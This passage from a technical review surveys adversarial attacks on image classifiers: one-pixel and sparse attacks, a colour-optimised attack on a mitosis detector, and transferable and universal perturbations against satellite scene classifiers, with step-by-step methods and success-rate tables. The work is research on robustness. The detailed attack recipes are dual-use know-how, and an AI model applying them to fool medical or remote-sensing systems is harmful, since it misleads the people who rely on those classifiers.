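| 224 × 224 (a common network input) | 50,176 | 1,574 | 0.005 levels |

Even on a CIFAR-10 photograph, changing one pixel can have no more effect than changing every pixel by a quarter of an intensity level, which is too small a change for an 8-bit image to store.

In the earlier river tile example, the weights had an average size of 0.01 and river led highway by 2 points. Turning one average pixel from black to white narrows that gap by 0.03 points, which would flip the label only if the two classes were almost tied, at about 50.7% to 49.3%. To close the 2-point gap with one pixel, the attacker has to find a pixel whose weights are about 67 times the average.

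A successful one-pixel attack therefore needs a network that is much more sensitive to some pixels than to others, an image that is already near a decision boundary, or some of both. Being near a boundary seems to matter a lot on ImageNet. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2023) note in *On the Strengths of Pure Evolutionary Algorithms in Generating Adversarial Examples* that the attack succeeded there mainly on photographs that the network had initially labelled with low confidence. On CIFAR-10, however, Su and colleagues changed the labels of 22.60% to 35.20% of the photographs that their networks had classified correctly. It's unlikely that so many were very close to a boundary, so some pixels probably matter far more than others.

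### Where the linear picture breaks down

The calculation treats a network as one sum over the whole image, but a convolutional network starts with many small sums. A 3 × 3 filter covers nine pixels at a time, and for nine pixels e · P is only 0.28. Within that filter, changing one pixel over its full range has about 3.5 times the effect of changing all nine by 8 levels. The single-pixel change has the larger effect in any region of fewer than 32 pixels.

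The next step is also nonlinear, because the network replaces negative values with zero. As an invented example, suppose a filter on a one-band image has nine weights, each of magnitude 3, and gives −1 before the attack. Changing all nine pixels by 8 levels raises this to at most about −0.15, so the filter's output after the replacement is still zero. Changing one pixel over its full range raises it to 2, which passes to the next layer. The gradient at the original image doesn't reveal this effect, because a tiny change to any of the nine pixels leaves this filter's output at zero.

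The linear picture can also predict a label change that does not happen. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) built the *SparseFool* attack on the assumption that the decision boundary near an image is almost flat. They expected to cross it in one step, but the image often kept its label. They explain that boundaries are flat only locally, and a strong change to a few pixels can move the image to where the boundary curves away.

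### Following one pixel through a network

Vargas and Su, two of the researchers behind the original one-pixel attack, traced what a changed pixel does inside a network in *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack*. Each convolutional layer produces feature maps, grids of numbers that record how strongly each filter responds at each position. A propagation map compares the feature maps of the original image with those of the attacked one. At each position in layer i, it takes the largest difference over all filters k:

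PMᵢ = maxₖ |FMᵢ,ₖ − FM′ᵢ,ₖ|

FM is the feature map of the original image, and FM′ is the feature map of the attacked image. The absolute value comes from the 2020 workshop version of *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack*. The 2019 formula lacks it, so its map would not show places where the attack only strengthened the responses. A second kind of map uses the average difference over all filters instead of the largest.

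Vargas and Su drew these maps for ResNet, a deep network with shortcuts between layers, on CIFAR-10 photographs. In one successful attack, the difference starts as a small spot and spreads from layer to layer until it strongly affects more than a quarter of the last layer's feature map. The largest differences grow and fade across the layers, while the average stays about the same.

They then moved the changed pixel to places where the attack failed. In one photograph, the difference had almost vanished by the last layer. In another, it spread at least as strongly as in the successful attack, and the network's confidence in the correct label fell from 99% to 52%. In a third, it also spread strongly, but confidence fell only from 100% to 99%. To succeed, the change therefore has to both reach the last layer and favour another class there. A propagation map shows only the size of the difference,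 not which class it favours.

Across 1,000 attacks, the 318 that succeeded and the 682 that failed also produced differences of very similar average size in every layer. The pixels changed in successful attacks were somewhat closer to the centre of the photograph. This pattern may not hold for satellite images, because photographs usually show their subject in the middle, while a tile labelled forest can be forest from edge to edge.

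Vargas and Su's locality test gives more detail about which pixels are vulnerable. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs on ResNet and on LeNet, a small early convolutional network. After every successful attack, they applied the same change to a random pixel and, separately, to one of the eight neighbours of the pixel first attacked, starting each time from the original photograph.

| | LeNet | ResNet |
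| --- | --- | --- |
| Original attack, share of the 5,000 photographs | 59% | 33% |
| Same change to a neighbouring pixel, share of the successful attacks | 33.1% | 31.3% |
| Same change to a random pixel, share of the successful attacks | 4.9% | 3.1% |

In the control test, strong changes to random pixels flipped at most one photograph in 20. They should have flipped many more if the photographs had simply been very close to a decision boundary. Pixels next to the attacked one worked seven to ten times as often, without any new search, so sensitivity varies across the image and extends over small areas.

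Vargas and Su conclude that the weak points are receptive fields rather than individual pixels. A receptive field is the part of the image that can influence a given unit in the network, and neighbouring pixels lie in mostly the same receptive fields. A 3 × 3 filter, for example, covers a pixel away from the edge in nine positions. Six of these also cover the pixel beside it, and four also cover a diagonal neighbour. Vargas and Su also point out that the neighbour rates are almost equal on two quite different networks, although the original attack worked nearly twice as often on LeNet.

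This explanation is plausible, but Vargas and Su overstate it when they write that a convolution gives the same result for nearby pixels. A filter generally has different weights at its nine positions, so moving the changed pixel by one place changes the sum. The attack failed at about two thirds of the neighbouring pixels, so the exact position still matters a good deal. Vargas and Su also tested only convolutional networks, and a comparison with a network without convolutional filters would be a stronger test of their idea.

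### How many pixels a larger photograph needs

One pixel is rarely enough to fool a classifier on a large photograph. Finding the smallest number of pixels that would be enough is computationally infeasible in general, so all the attacks below give upper limits on that number.

SparseFool is a white-box attack and works in four steps.

1. Use DeepFool to find a point just across the nearest decision boundary.
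2. Treat the boundary there as flat and use the gradient to give every colour value a weight.
3. Change the value with the largest weight until the image reaches the flat boundary. If the value hits 0 or 255 first, leave it there and continue with the next-largest weight.
4. Check the label. If it has not changed, start again from the altered image.

Modas and colleagues first tried a simpler method that ignored the limit in step 3. It fooled VGG-16 on almost all ImageNet photographs by changing 0.037% of the pixels, or about 19 in a 224 × 224 image, but many of the new colours lay outside the range that an image can store. Clipping them to between 0 and 255 lowered the success rate to 13%. Changing very few pixels in a large photograph is often not enough to fool a classifier, even when the attack can use the full colour range.

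SparseFool stays within the limit and fooled every network on all 4,000 ImageNet photographs tested, typically by changing 0.14% to 0.29% of the pixels. On CIFAR-10, Modas and colleagues also ran the one-pixel attack, adding pixels until it succeeded. It needed about two pixels per photograph, far fewer than SparseFool, but took minutes, while SparseFool took less than a second.

Bartlett and colleagues modified differential evolution so that the search also determines how many pixels to change. Each candidate is a list of pixels with new colours. In each generation, the program may add pixels to a list, delete one, or combine lists in the usual way. Of their two gradient-free attacks, Pixel-SOO optimises only for flipping the label, while Pixel-MOO also optimises for a short list.

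They tested both attacks on 50 ImageNet photographs of 224 × 224 pixels. The network VGG19 had labelled each one correctly with 80% to 90% confidence, which excluded both borderline and especially secure cases. On the closely related VGG16, both attacks changed the label of every photograph in at least one of ten runs. Pixel-MOO typically changed 6 pixels in the easiest photograph and 140 in the hardest.

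| Attack | Photographs | Network | Typical number of changed pixels | Tested by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-pixel attack with added pixels | 100 from CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | 1.5 | Modas and colleagues |
| One-pixel attack with added pixels | 100 from CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 2 | Modas and colleagues |
| SparseFool | 10,000 from CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | 11 | Modas and colleagues |
| SparseFool | 10,000 from CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 13 | Modas and colleagues |
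| SparseFool | 4,000 from ImageNet | VGG-16 | 90 | Modas and colleagues |
| SparseFool | 4,000 from ImageNet | DenseNet-161 | 146 | Modas and colleagues |
| Pixel-SOO | 50 from ImageNet | VGG16 | 67 | Bartlett and colleagues |
| Pixel-MOO | 50 from ImageNet | VGG16 | 54 | Bartlett and colleagues |

The figures in the SparseFool and one-pixel rows are median percentages converted to pixels, assuming the usual 224 × 224 input for ImageNet. They include photographs that the network misclassified before the attack, which probably lowers the counts slightly. The Pixel-SOO and Pixel-MOO rows are averages over the 50 photographs.

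SparseFool changes about eight times as many pixels to fool the ImageNet VGG network as to fool the CIFAR-10 one. The ImageNet images have 49 times as many pixels, so the attack changes a smaller share of each image. Image size alone doesn't explain the eightfold increase, because the networks and the number of classes also differ.

Changing more pixels also reduces the number of queries the search needs. Pixel-SOO took 32 generations of 20 candidates on average, or about 640 queries, and Pixel-MOO took about 1,800. Su and colleagues reported between 12,400 and 25,600 for a single pixel. Pixel-SOO and Pixel-MOO both stopped five generations after the label first changed, so a longer run might have found attacks that change fewer pixels.

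Bartlett and colleagues also report that their attacks beat BMI-FGSM, a black-box relative of FGSM, which fooled VGG16 on only 11 of the 50 photographs. That comparison is weak because, in the one case they illustrate, the BMI-FGSM program labelled a grey fox as a garbage truck before any attack. They suspect the error came from how the program prepares images.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) use random search in *Sparse-RS*. The attack makes a random change to the best perturbation so far and keeps the change if the classifier's scores move in the attacker's favor. They report that it outperforms all earlier attacks that limit the number of changed pixels, including white-box ones, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Su and colleagues found that random search did worse than differential evolution, but their version drew each guess independently of earlier ones.

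An attacker with neither gradients nor scores would have to rely on perturbations made for another network, and such sparse changes transfer poorly. Modas and colleagues made perturbations for VGG-16, ResNet-101 and DenseNet-161 and tested each on the other two networks. As a separate baseline, they set the same number of randomly chosen colour values to 0 or 255.

| Target network | SparseFool perturbations from the other two networks | Random changes |
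| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 25.3% and 28.2% | 18.2% |
| ResNet-101 | 10.8% and 17.5% | 13.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 8.2% and 12.1% | 14.5% |

On DenseNet-161, the computed perturbations did worse than random ones. The comparison isn't exact, because the random changes always go to an extreme and their number matches the target network instead of the source. Still, much of the apparent transfer could come from photographs whose predicted class changes under almost any strong disturbance.

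### Hiding the changed pixels

The attacks described so far can use glaring colours. Modas and colleagues tested how much SparseFool depends on this by limiting each change to a set number of intensity levels, using 100 ImageNet photographs and ResNet-101. The attack succeeded on every photograph at every limit. Raising the limit above about 25 levels hardly reduced the number of pixels the attack needed.

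This differs from the linear calculation, which predicts that, with equal weights, halving the permitted change should double the number of pixels. Perhaps SparseFool can't make good use of very strong changes because it relies on a flat boundary. An attacker who can change around a hundred pixels can make each change much less conspicuous.

With a single pixel, there is much less room for this. Korpihalkola, Sipola and Kokkonen, in *Color-Optimized One-Pixel Attack Against Digital Pathology Images*, attacked a publicly available detector that looks for dividing cells (mitosis), a possible sign of cancer, in images of breast tissue. The images are 64 × 64 pixels, the same size as a EuroSAT tile. In an earlier attack on this detector, they had produced bright yellow pixels that a person could easily spot. This time, their differential evolution minimised

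0.6 × (confidence in mitosis) + 0.4 × (colour difference),

where the colour difference compares the new pixel with the average of its eight neighbours. They chose the two weights by trial, looking for pixels that were hard to see.

They ran the attack on 1,771 images in which the detector was at least 90% confident of mitosis.

| Confidence in mitosis | Lowest | 10th percentile | 20th percentile | Median | Mean |
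| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the attack | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| After the attack | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.78 |

If 0.5 is the dividing line, the attack flipped between 10% and 20% of the images. It hardly affected a typical image, but confidence fell sharply in a minority, which is consistent with only some images containing a very sensitive spot. Korpihalkola and colleagues say that the attack succeeds less often than one that ignores colour, and they attribute this to a conflict between its two goals. The most successful pixels were brown, which is close to the red of the tissue but still visible to someone who knows where to look. The researchers didn't test how often people notice these pixels.

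The opposite attack, from normal tissue to mitosis, failed on all 2,849 images. The highest confidence it reached was 0.43, even though Korpihalkola and colleagues lowered the weight on colour difference to 0.3. They suggest that normal images are lighter and more varied, which makes it harder to imitate a dark, dividing cell.

Distance to the decision boundary is a simpler explanation. With two classes, a confidence p corresponds to a score gap of ln(p / (1 − p)). The median mitosis image had a mitosis confidence of 0.98, which corresponds to a gap of about 3.9. The median normal image had a mitosis confidence of 0.00001, so the attack would have had to close a gap of about 11.5.

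### The state of the evidence

For *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) searched Google Scholar, Scopus and Web of Science for studies from October 2017 to February 2026 and kept 32. They report removing 3,647 of the 3,929 records they found as duplicates. But 3,113 of the records came from Google Scholar alone, so unless that list consisted mostly of repeats, they must have also removed many records that were not duplicates. They also couldn't obtain 25 of the 73 papers that passed the first screening. The review is a helpful guide to the field, but it may have missed relevant work.

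Most of the 32 studies in the review used a narrow range of images, often CIFAR-10 or the MNIST digits. The review rates the data as highly diverse in only four studies, and its overview of datasets lists only one remote-sensing study, which used hyperspectral images. It counts 28 studies as reproducible, although only two came with a complete code repository. Differential evolution remains the most common search method.

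The studies also differ in their networks, goals and measures, so Morshed and colleagues warn against ranking attacks by their published success rates. Most studies give a success rate, but few report the attack's query count or running time. One table in the review lists three that do, while another passage lists four different ones.

Some of the review's other statements need similar care.

- The abstract says that changing one pixel can "reliably" cause confident errors. Su and colleagues' rates on correctly classified CIFAR-10 photographs don't support this, and neither do the pathology results. Later in the review, Morshed and colleagues themselves call the practical feasibility of the attack limited.
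- The review credits Su and colleagues with a success rate of 58.68% on LeNet. That figure matches the 2,934 successes in 5,000 photographs from the locality test by Vargas and Su.
- It gives a range of 42% to 71% for differential evolution on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but elsewhere reports about 16% for ImageNet.
- For the earlier pathology attack, one table gives a success rate of 91% in turning mitosis into normal tissue. Another describes the 91% as success in reducing the detector's confidence, from 0.96 to 0.10. That drop is itself about 90%, so the figure may not be a share of flipped images at all.

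More recent work has moved towards larger images and fewer queries. According to the review, OPA4HR, which is designed for high-resolution images, roughly halves the number of queries on convolutional networks. *GreedyPixel* (2025), a black-box attack that works through an image pixel by pixel, was more effective on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. With a limited number of queries, it could change only some of the pixels in a large photograph. Su and colleagues faced the same difficulty with their fixed search budget.

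Vision transformers split an image into patches and weigh the patches against one another. None of the 32 studies measured whether this protects against a one-pixel attack, which is the largest gap in the evidence. Morshed and colleagues consider it possible that a patch dilutes the effect of a single pixel, but they acknowledge that this is untested in their sample. Even so, a chart in their review lists transformers among the models that make natural images less vulnerable.

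The earlier arithmetic gives the dilution idea some support. A common transformer uses patches of 16 × 16 pixels and combines each patch's 256 pixels in one linear step. For 256 pixels, e · P is 8, so a dense change of 8 levels has eight times the effect of a single-pixel change, whereas in a 3 × 3 filter the single-pixel change had the larger effect. However, the later layers are far from linear and could still amplify a small difference. *GreedyPixel* reports high success rates on a transformer with 16 × 16 patches, so these networks are not immune to pixel-by-pixel attacks, but that result doesn't show how few pixels would be enough.

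## Faint whole-image changes to satellite scene classifiers

Dense perturbations work very well against satellite scene classifiers when the attacker has the network's gradients. Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, ran BIM for five small steps against four networks, and each network then mislabelled at least 99.5% of the AID test images. An attacker who doesn't know the network, or who wants one perturbation that works on every image, has a harder task but still often succeeds.

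### The experiments of Chen and colleagues

In *Adversarial Example in Remote Sensing Image Recognition*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned two pretrained convolutional networks, InceptionV1 and ResNet50, separately on UC Merced, NWPU-RESISC45 and CLRS. CLRS has 15,000 tiles of 256 × 256 pixels in 25 classes. They attacked the six resulting classifiers with FGSM and BIM. They present their work as the first on adversarial examples in remote sensing, but Xu and Ghamisi credit an earlier study by Czaja and colleagues (2018).

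An attack counted as a success only if the network labelled the original image correctly and the altered image incorrectly, both with confidence above 0.7. In one example, the network labelled an image "airplane" with 99.81% confidence before the attack and "beach" with 99.87% confidence after it.

Every wrong label they counted therefore came with high confidence. But the rule treats an attack as failed if it flips a tile to a wrong class at 60% confidence, or if the tile keeps its label while confidence drops from 99% to 51%.

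| Dataset | Network | Test accuracy without attack | FGSM successes | BIM successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UC Merced | InceptionV1 | 71.73% | 0 (0.00%) | 13 (0.77%) |
| UC Merced | ResNet50 | 78.52% | 1,449 (86.25%) | 1,450 (86.31%) |
| NWPU-RESISC45 | InceptionV1 | 86.71% | 28 (0.11%) | 94 (0.37%) |
| NWPU-RESISC45 | ResNet50 | 89.62% | 3,608 (14.32%) | 3,608 (14.32%) |
| CLRS | InceptionV1 | 81.17% | 56 (0.47%) | 130 (1.08%) |
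| CLRS | ResNet50 | 84.24% | 1,927 (16.06%) | 1,933 (16.11%) |

The percentages here are the published counts divided by the number of images. For InceptionV1 on NWPU-RESISC45, Chen and colleagues report 0.37% for FGSM and 11.11% for BIM. They seem to have swapped the two rates and misprinted 0.11% as 11.11%.

The published rates are numerically consistent only if the attacked images include both the training and test sets. The network had therefore been trained on about four fifths of the attacked images, and its accuracy on those was above 99%. Chen and colleagues describe the strength ε only as "a small positive integer" and report no accuracy after the attack, so their results can't be compared directly with those on photographs.

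The near-zero rates for InceptionV1 are poor evidence that it resists attack. With changes of only 2 levels out of 255, Kurakin and colleagues roughly halved a later Inception network's accuracy on photographs. It's more likely that many labels changed on the satellite tiles too, but with confidence below 0.7. On ResNet50, the results for BIM and FGSM are almost identical, although BIM normally beats FGSM, so BIM's extra steps had almost no effect.

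Chen and colleagues also argue that larger and more varied datasets protect a classifier, because UC Merced, the smallest of the three, has by far the highest rates. This pattern holds only for ResNet50. InceptionV1's rates are all tiny, and the highest are on CLRS. Xu and Ghamisi's results also count against the argument, because their attacks transferred better on AID, with 5,000 training images in 30 classes, than on UC Merced, with 1,050 in 21.

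A larger follow-up by Chen and others, *An Empirical Study of Adversarial Examples on Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification* (2021), tested eight networks on six datasets with four attacks. Its abstract reports success rates above 98% in all 48 combinations of network and dataset. A reader's notes on the paper, *《An empirical study of adversarial examples on remote sensing image scene classification》论文阅读*, list the optical datasets as AID, UC Merced, NWPU-RESISC45 and the 13-band version of EuroSAT, and the attacks as FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's method. The notes give 98% as each network's average, which is more plausible than 98% for every attack.

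DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's method search for a perturbation that changes the label and try to keep it small, so a success rate near 100% is expected. The jump from 14% to 98% on some of the same data therefore doesn't mean that classifiers became weaker in two years. For these attacks, the size of the perturbation is more informative than the success rate. According to the notes, the researchers measured this size by L2 norm, and a larger value meant either a weaker attack or a more robust network.

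The follow-up also reports that the problem is less serious for optical images with richer information. But the notes describe a negative correlation between richness and perturbation size, which would mean that richer images need smaller changes and are easier to attack. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, so I would not rely on either to judge which satellite images are safer.

The researchers caution that an attacker can't apply a perturbation that covers the whole image to a real scene on the ground. All the attacks in this section alter the digital image.

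### Which wrong label the classifier gives

Chen and colleagues noticed that the wrong labels cluster in a few classes, most often beach, which they call attack selectivity. To explain it, they reduced the features from ResNet50's last layer to a few dimensions with t-SNE and measured how far images lay from the centre of each class. In their UC Merced examples, the wrong labels mostly came from the five nearest classes.

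It makes sense that a small perturbation would move an image into a class that is close by in the network's feature space, even if the two classes don't look alike to a person, such as airplane and beach. The distances between classes are rough, because t-SNE preserves close neighbourhoods much better than the distances between clusters, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored the clusters' shapes.

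Researchers disagree about whether the wrong classes assigned to perturbed images depend on the network. The 2021 follow-up found that images of one class end up in the same few wrong classes whatever the network or attack. Two later studies found that the wrong classes vary with the network. *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2024) used cloud-shaped perturbations on UC Merced, and *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) used artificial fog. Both attribute the variation to the networks' different decision boundaries, and add that similarity between classes or the images themselves also matters. Clouds and fog are much more visible than the perturbations in the 2021 study and may push images in other directions, so both findings could be right.

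### Attacking a network the attacker has never seen

Perturbations made on a surrogate don't always transfer. Xu and Ghamisi cite earlier satellite experiments in which images made to fool AlexNet hardly affected ResNet or DenseNet. Their Mixup-Attack is designed to transfer better by disturbing the surrogate's first layers, which detect simple spatial detail and behave similarly in different networks. Later layers differ more, so a perturbation aimed at the surrogate's final scores may exploit a weakness that the target doesn't share.

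The attack works as follows.

1. Train a surrogate. In the experiments, it learned from the same training images as the targets.
2. Make a mixed image x̃ by averaging ten random training images, each from a different class: x̃ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀) / 10.
3. Feed the mixed image and the image under attack to the surrogate, and record the features f after its first pooling layer, an early layer that shrinks the feature maps.
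4. Compute the loss L = L_mix + β · L_ce. The first part, L_mix = −Σ f(x) · log(f(x) / f(x̃)), rewards features that resemble those of the mixed image. The second, L_ce, is the usual classification loss, with a small weight β of 0.0005.
5. Compute the gradient of L for every pixel value, divide it by the sum of its absolute values, and add the result to a running total g. This running total is the momentum.
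6. Change the image by g divided by its largest absolute value, clip the result to the valid range, and return to step 3. Stop after five rounds.

The attack aims for the mixed image, which doesn't properly belong to any class. Momentum keeps the attack moving in directions that recur from step to step. The gradient at any single step partly reflects quirks of the surrogate, and those quirks are less likely to carry over to another network.

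In a variant, Mixcut-Attack, the mixed image consists of ten horizontal strips cut from different images, and β is 0.005.

Each step changes the most affected pixel value by 1 and the others by less, so no value can change by more than 5 in total. Xu and Ghamisi don't state the scale, but it's presumably 0 to 255, because their altered images look almost unchanged, and a step of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1 could turn black into white.

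They split each dataset in half, trained on one half and attacked the other. The table gives the share of AID test images that each target mislabelled when ResNet18 was the surrogate.

| Target | No attack | FGSM | BIM | Mixup-Attack | Mixcut-Attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 10.26% | 22.52% | 47.80% | 81.70% | 81.74% |
| VGG16 | 10.00% | 28.70% | 71.18% | 75.60% | 86.54% |
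| Inception-v3 | 7.02% | 38.58% | 56.40% | 77.00% | 76.52% |
| ResNet101 | 7.08% | 29.36% | 69.02% | 92.08% | 90.26% |
| DenseNet121 | 4.50% | 31.68% | 75.92% | 84.86% | 89.84% |
| DenseNet201 | 3.70% | 24.22% | 71.64% | 81.64% | 90.40% |
| RegNetX-400MF | 5.62% | 24.16% | 56.06% | 76.34% | 80.82% |
| RegNetX-16GF | 4.16% | 22.74% | 60.48% | 87.04% | 86.66% |

Xu and Ghamisi call these shares success rates, but they include images that the target already got wrong. The first column shows how much these original errors could inflate the rates. The effect is small for the strong attacks. Even if all of AlexNet's original errors remained errors, Mixcut-Attack still flipped about 80% of the images that AlexNet had classified correctly. For FGSM on AlexNet, original errors could account for nearly half of the reported rate.

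On UC Merced, the attacks transferred less well, but the pattern is similar.

| Target | No attack | BIM | Mixcut-Attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 9.72% | 42.48% | 69.14% |
| VGG16 | 6.96% | 48.38% | 80.48% |
| Inception-v3 | 3.72% | 31.71% | 64.29% |
| ResNet101 | 4.20% | 45.24% | 71.90% |
| DenseNet121 | 2.96% | 50.57% | 82.86% |
| DenseNet201 | 2.67% | 46.86% | 73.62% |
| RegNetX-400MF | 5.43% | 43.52% | 72.67% |
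| RegNetX-16GF | 2.10% | 29.33% | 65.14% |

BIM is a fairer baseline than FGSM here, because FGSM takes one step of size 1 while the other attacks take five. Xu and Ghamisi say that their attacks beat the others by a large margin whenever the surrogate and target differ. This is usually true, but with AlexNet as the surrogate and DenseNet121 as the target on AID, Mixup-Attack reached 47.18% and BIM 45.80%.

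The choice of surrogate also matters. Mixup-Attack fooled every other network on more than 77% of AID images when DenseNet121 was the surrogate, but on 56% to 81% with RegNetX-400MF, depending on the network.

### How much of the gain comes from the early layers

Xu and Ghamisi tested the parts of their attack separately on one pair of networks, with ResNet18 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the target.

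| Parts of the attack | UC Merced | AID |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classification loss only | 31.71% | 56.40% |
| With the mixed image (Mixup) | 64.57% | 64.54% |
| With the mixed image (Mixup) and momentum | 70.86% | 77.00% |
| With the mixed image (Mixcut) | 43.05% | 61.28% |
| With the mixed image (Mixcut) and momentum | 64.29% | 76.52% |

Momentum added more than the mixed image in every comparison except Mixup-Attack on UC Merced, one of the four. Momentum was already a known way to strengthen attacks, but Xu and Ghamisi didn't include BIM with momentum among their baselines. Some of the advantage in the earlier tables may therefore come from momentum rather than from early layers or mixed images.

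Attacks on features have still remained popular. Zhu, Ma and colleagues argue in *Generating Adversarial Examples Against Remote Sensing Scene Classification via Feature Approximation* that these attacks suit satellite scenes especially well because scene classifiers rely mainly on spatial and texture information.

### The UAE-RS images

Xu and Ghamisi published their adversarial images as a dataset, UAE-RS, so that other researchers could test networks and defences on them. The scene-classification part contains 1,050 UC Merced images and 5,000 AID images, all made with Mixcut-Attack on ResNet18. They tested 16 networks on these images. Accuracy for the networks other than ResNet18 fell from 90–98% to 17–41% on UC Merced, and from 88–96% to 6–23% on AID.

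They conclude that deeper networks generally resist these attacks better, but their figures support this only weakly. ResNet101 did slightly better than ResNet50 on both datasets. But on AID, DenseNet201 did slightly worse than DenseNet121, and AlexNet, the shallowest network, kept more of its accuracy than most of the deep ones. AlexNet is also very different from ResNet18, and that difference may have protected it.

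The UAE-RS results imply that Inception-v3 mislabelled 75.14% of the UC Merced images, but the paper's other tables give 64.29% for the same attack, so this entry needs caution. The remaining UC Merced figures agree across the tables.

A fixed set of images makes networks easy to compare, but it overstates the robustness of any network that differs from ResNet18. An attacker could choose a more suitable surrogate, and one with access to the new network's gradients wouldn't need a surrogate.

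### One perturbation for many images

Xu and Ghamisi call their images "universal" because each one fools many networks, but every image still has its own perturbation. In the older use of the term, a universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker can add to almost any image. An attacker could compute such a pattern before seeing the images they want to alter.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2022) made perturbations of this second kind in *Universal adversarial perturbation for remote sensing images*. They used PatternNet, a dataset of 256 × 256 tiles with 38 classes and 800 images per class, and attacked four networks that were between 94% and 99.8% accurate.

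The method trains an encoder-decoder, a network that compresses its input and then expands it again, to turn random noise into a perturbation the size of a tile. The program adds this perturbation to each of 1,900 training images, submits the results to the classifier, and adjusts the encoder-decoder so that the classifier makes more errors. No pixel value may change by more than 10 levels during training.

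Wang and colleagues then find the regions that most influence the classifier across the training images. They strengthen the perturbation there and weaken it elsewhere. They don't mention clipping the strengthened values, so some may exceed the limit of 10.

Each perturbation was tested on 9,158 other images, using both the network it was made for and the other three. The table gives the share of images mislabelled.

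| Perturbation made on | VGG16 | VGG19 | ResNet34 | ResNet101 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16 | 95.75% | 92.78% | 85.93% | 86.76% |
| VGG19 | 93.46% | 94.74% | 88.03% | 84.23% |
| ResNet34 | 76.10% | 72.30% | 96.26% | 86.31% |
| ResNet101 | 84.22% | 81.67% | 91.13% | 97.09% |

The 97.09% fooling rate in the abstract is for ResNet101 attacked with the perturbation made using that network. Perturbations fooled other networks on between 72% and 93% of images, so they generalize to a considerable degree across both images and networks. These rates include images that the networks misclassified before the attack, which add at most about 6 percentage points for the VGG networks and 0.3 for the ResNets.

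These faint perturbations have reported L2 sizes of 3,288 to 3,879, which correspond to a typical change of 7 to 9 levels in each of a tile's 196,608 values. This is more than Xu and Ghamisi's limit of 5, and the larger changes make high success rates easier to reach.

The method's success rate is at most 1.4 percentage points higher than that of the best older method Wang and colleagues compared it with. Adjusting the perturbation by region also hardly changes the success rate. The main benefit of this adjustment is that it lowers the perturbation's L2 size, by 7% to 19% on three of the networks. The paper gives two conflicting sizes for ResNet34.

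The wrong labels were very concentrated. On VGG19, more than 88% of the images ended up in three classes. The attacker doesn't choose those classes, so Wang and colleagues go too far in calling this equivalent to a targeted attack. The concentration is also less surprising than the clustering Chen and colleagues found, because adding the same pattern to every image pushes them all in a similar direction, and many will end up in the same classes.

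### What transfer between networks does and does not show

In both studies, the surrogate and the target were trained on the same dataset, with the same classes, image sources and range of resolutions, and differed only in architecture. The results show that an attacker doesn't need the target's weights or design, but they don't show whether the attacker needs the target's training data or something very similar.

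That is a serious limitation for satellite images, because a company or agency may train its classifier on private images from another satellite, with a different ground sample distance and different classes. A surrogate trained on AID might respond to quite different details than that classifier does, or to the same ones, particularly if both networks started from ImageNet weights. Neither Xu and Ghamisi nor Wang and colleagues tested this.

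Xu and Ghamisi also ran their attack on two datasets for labelling every pixel instead of the whole tile. Vaihingen consists of aerial images with a ground sample distance of 9 cm, and Zurich Summer consists of QuickBird satellite images at 0.62 m. They again trained the surrogate and target on the same dataset, and measured performance with the mean F1 score, which accounts for both missed pixels and false alarms.

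| Network | Vaihingen, before and after | Zurich Summer, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| U-Net | 83.61 → 16.09 | 80.78 → 56.58 |
| PSPNet | 83.11 → 21.43 | 77.55 → 65.39 |
| SegNet | 78.70 → 17.84 | 75.59 → 35.58 |
| LinkNet | 82.30 → 24.36 | 79.98 → 48.67 |

The attack was far less effective on the satellite images. The two datasets differ in city, camera and classes as well as resolution, and each test set contains only five large images, so the difference can't be confidently attributed to the satellite images' coarser resolution. Still, the results suggest that a transfer rate measured on sharp aerial images may not hold for satellite ones.

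### Vision transformers and models for Earth observation

These classification experiments all use convolutional networks. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023), a benchmark by Mei, Lian and colleagues, added vision transformers. It covers 19 convolutional networks and four transformers (two versions of ViT and two of Swin), all trained on half of AID. Mei and colleagues attacked them using FGSM, PGD, Carlini and Wagner's method, FGSM with momentum, and AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. They ran the attacks with and without access to the target classifier.

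They also tested seven kinds of ordinary disturbance, such as rain, fog and sensor noise, at five strengths each. The transformers were more robust than the convolutional networks, and larger versions of a network usually did better than smaller ones. These results are weak evidence about deliberate attacks, because networks tolerate random noise far better than crafted perturbations.

The Debrief's *Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning for Remote Sensing Expose AI’s “Blind Spot”*, a news report on the benchmark, says momentum can greatly improve the performance of even relatively weak models. This seems to refer to their performance as surrogates, which would fit the results of Xu and Ghamisi's test of the separate parts.

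Many newer systems start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data that users adapt to particular tasks. According to *REOBench* (2025), earlier robustness research in remote sensing had studied only models built for a single task. *RemoteShield* (2026) studies models that answer questions about satellite images in text. It found that realistic disturbances to the image or question make these models less reliable, and it proposes a training method that reduces this effect. Those disturbances are not crafted to fool the model, so the improvement may not carry over to attacks.

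In *GeoThreat*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) used a targeted attack on such models, with another image as the target. For example, an attacker might alter a picture of a residential area until a model describes it as a car park.

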